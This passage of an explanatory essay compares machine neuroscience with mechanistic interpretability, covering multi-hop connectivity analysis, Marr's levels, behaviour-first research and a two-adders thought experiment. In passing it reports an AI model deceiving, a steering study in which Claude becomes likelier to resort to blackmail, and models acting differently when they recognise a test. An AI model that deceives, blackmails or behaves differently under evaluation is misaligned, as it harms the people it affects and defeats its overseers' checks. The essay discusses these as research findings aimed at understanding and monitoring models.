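*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that the two views may be compatible. Its method follows routes through several connections, or "hops". Suppose unit A connects to units B and C with weights of 0.5 each, and B and C connect to unit D with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A has no direct connection to D, but if the units simply pass on their weighted input, its total influence is

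(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The computation looks distributed to an experimenter who silences B, because an influence of 0.3 remains, but localized to one who studies D, where both routes converge. The method needs only the network's connections, so it is attractive for studying brains, where researchers can't test every natural stimulus. However, the connections show which routes a network could use, not which ones it uses for a particular input.

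Researchers disagree about which methods are top-down. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call all of mechanistic interpretability top-down, because it begins with a model's behaviour and looks for the mechanism responsible. Vilas and colleagues call it bottom-up, in line with Olah's aim of studying networks without a theory in advance, but they point out that bottom-up work makes assumptions too. For example, before a program can search for circuits, someone has to decide whether the parts of a circuit are neurons or directions. Cognitive neuroscientists have had the same argument since their field began, and both sides have made exaggerated promises.

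A second proposal is that machine neuroscience should explain a network at several of Marr's levels, whereas mechanistic interpretability concentrates on one. He and colleagues use deception as an example:

- At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as a lie for an AI system, and which features of a situation determine whether it lies.
- At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents both the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines these to produce an answer.
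- At the implementation level, they would look for the layers, attention heads or units that carry this out.

They think that most interpretability research has addressed implementation and that the computational level remains underexplored. Without studying that level, a researcher might find a circuit for false statements and call it a deception circuit, although a model can also say something false because it is mistaken or writing fiction. The definition of mechanistic interpretability still allows its researchers to study all three levels.

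The two fields differ more clearly in what counts as a finished explanation. Under the strictest definitions, a mechanistic interpretability researcher has to recover the whole algorithm, but a machine neuroscientist can stop at a tested causal claim, such as the finding that strengthening the "desperate" vector makes Claude more likely to resort to blackmail. That claim is useful for monitoring a model even if nobody knows the steps in between. It is also easier to get wrong, because an intervention can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

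### One field under two names?

Many researchers would regard these differences as matters of emphasis. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability, in its broad sense, as the search for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. On that definition, most machine neuroscience is mechanistic interpretability. The paper also compares the field's interventions to brain stimulation and to experiments that switch off genes.

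The methods support this view, since researchers under both names use probes, silence units, steer with vectors and look for interpretable directions. The people also overlap. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee both co-wrote the multilevel proposal by He and colleagues. Gurnee was later the first author of the studies of line breaks and of Claude's workspace.

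The best argument for a distinction is that some work compares networks with brains. Hagendorff and colleagues separate such comparisons from mechanistic interpretability. A neuroscientist may care mainly about whether a language model predicts activity in the auditory cortex, which an engineer doesn't need to know to reverse-engineer the model.

But this covers only part of machine neuroscience. The case for treating machine neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability as a single field is stronger for studies that record from a network and intervene on it to explain the network's own behaviour. Neuroscience contributes experimental designs to these studies, such as localizers and double dissociations, and a long record of how those designs can fail. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can use both without renaming their field.

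### Why start with behaviour?

In *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and his colleagues criticized the belief that better tools for manipulating neurons would be enough to explain behaviour. They argued that researchers should usually analyse a task and the behaviour it produces first, since this is the best way to discover the behaviour's component processes. Researchers can then intervene on neurons to test whether a proposed cause is real.

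One reason He and colleagues give is that researchers don't know in advance which level of a brain's organization matters for a given behaviour. Researchers may record single cells when the explanation lies in a population, or the reverse. He and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, in which each bird may follow a rule such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could find that rule by examining one bird alone.

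Another reason is that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so a researcher who has described one circuit in detail still doesn't know which details matter. Without a good description of the behaviour, the researcher may not know what the circuit is supposed to explain. Jonas and Kording's lesions had this problem, since "drawing the first frame of Donkey Kong" isn't a single function of a microprocessor.

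Researchers also need to study the right kind of behaviour. In a podcast interview, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience*, Krakauer described behaviour as actions an animal takes to achieve its goals, ideally in conditions like those of its natural life. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably ordinary use. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so even an accurate account of its behaviour in tests might not describe how it behaves in ordinary use.

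Hagendorff and colleagues add practical reasons for studying behaviour. A model's behaviour affects people, and researchers still know too little about its weights and activations to predict most of that behaviour. Behavioural experiments are about as easy on a very large model as on a small one. They are also the only kind that outsiders can run on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. But the developer can change such a model without notice, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

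Starting with behaviour doesn't always work. In the line-break study, the researchers could describe the task precisely but still needed the features inside Claude to identify the task's parts.

### Two adders that pass every test

The strongest argument for studying a network's internal states is that two systems can give the same answers by different methods, as the lookup table and the number line did with single digits. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that inputs and outputs are not enough to establish the mechanism between them.

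Both machines correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, for all 10,000 possible problems. The first machine uses the method children learn at school. For 27 + 35, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62. The second machine has a table of 10,000 stored sums and looks up the entry for 27 + 35.

As with the digit-adding networks, an intervention distinguishes the two machines. Holding the carry at 0 makes the carrying machine's answer ten too low on all 4,500 problems where the last digits add up to 10 or more, while erasing one entry in the lookup machine's table makes only one sum wrong.

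Better behavioural tests could also tell the two machines apart, although someone has to think of the right ones. The carrying machine could add 127 and 135 by repeating its procedure for a third column, while the lookup machine has no entry for them. The carrying machine might also take longer on problems with a carry. Psychologists use patterns of errors and response times in much the same way. However, a lookup machine with a larger table and a built-in delay would pass both tests.

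The mechanism also determines how strong the evidence from a passed test is. Suppose each machine has one fault. The lookup machine has a single wrong entry, while the carrying machine writes 3 instead of 2 whenever it adds 7 and 5 in the last column. This fault affects 100 problems, one for each combination of tens digits. An inspector tries 1,000 different problems chosen at random.

| Machine | Problems affected by the fault | Chance that the inspector misses it |
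|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1 | 90% |
| Carrying | 100 | about 1 in 40,000 |

A perfect score on the inspector's 1,000 problems is therefore good evidence that the carrying machine has no such fault, but poor evidence that the lookup machine has none. To tell which case applies, the inspector has to know something about how the machine works. Real models can be harder to classify than either machine. Claude, for example, adds partly by estimating and partly from memory.

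Theory-of-mind tests of language models raise the same difficulty. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief stories like the one about Anna's keys. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, which still required the model to reason about a false belief, and its performance fell sharply. GPT-3's original score was therefore weak evidence that it could reason about beliefs.

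Ullman's result is also a success for behavioural research, because he exposed the problem without examining the model's internal states. The two sides differ on what would follow if a model passed the harder stories too. Millière and Buckner note that a test designed for people depends on assumptions about how people solve it, and a language model might reach the same answers by combining patterns from its training text. Each new control can rule out one such alternative. An experimenter would have more direct evidence if changing the model's representation of Anna's belief made its prediction change to match.

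*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* compares this dispute with the history of psychology. Behaviourists in the mid-twentieth century tried to explain people entirely by stimulus and response, but they couldn't account for language learning or working memory. The paper argues that most deep learning research still makes the behaviourist assumption. The comparison fits benchmark scores better than it fits machine psychology, whose experiments are designed to reveal what happens inside the model. The paper treats behavioural and internal explanations as complementary.

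### Olah's appeal to neuroscientists

If neuroscientists have the right training for this work, AI companies might want to recruit them. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, tried to recruit neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational and systems neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), by a neuroscientist in the audience, describes it from notes and memory.

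Olah told the audience that they could help AI researchers understand the systems they were building. He argued that language models have neurons, as brains do, but are much easier to study. If scientists can't understand a language model, they probably can't understand a brain. He also said that only "two to three years" were left to influence the impact of AI.

The attendee largely accepted the technical arguments but thought Olah had misjudged his listeners. An openly hostile question after the talk drew applause. Ten years earlier, neuroscience suited both people who wanted to understand intelligent systems and people who wanted to understand brains. Since then, many of the first group have moved to AI research, which has far more money, and those who stayed in neuroscience tend to care about animals and brains. The attendee admits being more interested in the intelligence of worms than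 in superhuman intelligence.

This is one person's impression of a single evening, but the difference in aims is real. Fedorenko and Toneva study language models partly to understand human language, whereas Olah was asking neuroscientists to study the models for their own sake.

### What a separate discipline would need

A separate discipline would need shared standards of evidence more than a name, as the history of probing shows. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that early probing studies often lacked proper baselines, and many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers later introduced stricter controls. Newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have since faced many of the same objections, and their users are again debating how to show that a feature has a causal role.

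Shared standards would state what evidence each kind of claim requires. To claim that some units are specialized for grammar, for instance, a researcher might have to report a double dissociation, a control lesion that accounts for unusually active units, and a test on new material. Reviewers could then reject a paper that offered only a single dissociation, whatever field it came from.

Researchers would also need training in both areas. A neuroscientist may know how to design a lesion study but not how a transformer's residual stream works, while a programmer may have the opposite problem. People now enter by separate routes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety, as a main entry point for newcomers from outside machine learning. Some university teaching already combines the subjects. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, which van Duijn, van der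 Meer and colleagues (2026) wrote for their graduate course, has chapters on language model behaviour, mechanistic interpretability and cognition. These are separate topics within a course on AI agents, which is far less than a full degree in machine neuroscience.

Finally, researchers would need a venue whose reviewers understand both the networks and the experimental designs. A study that lesions a language model and compares it with stroke patients could go to a machine learning conference, a language-processing conference or a neuroscience journal, and the reviewers at each would probably find different faults in it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have tended to create new workshops instead of submitting to the existing BlackBoxNLP workshop, although its organizers invited them to a panel in 2023 to connect the two communities.

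A new conference for machine neuroscience could repeat that split, leaving a third group to rediscover the work of the other two. Joint sessions at existing conferences would be less risky and would let researchers try common standards before deciding whether they need a separate discipline.
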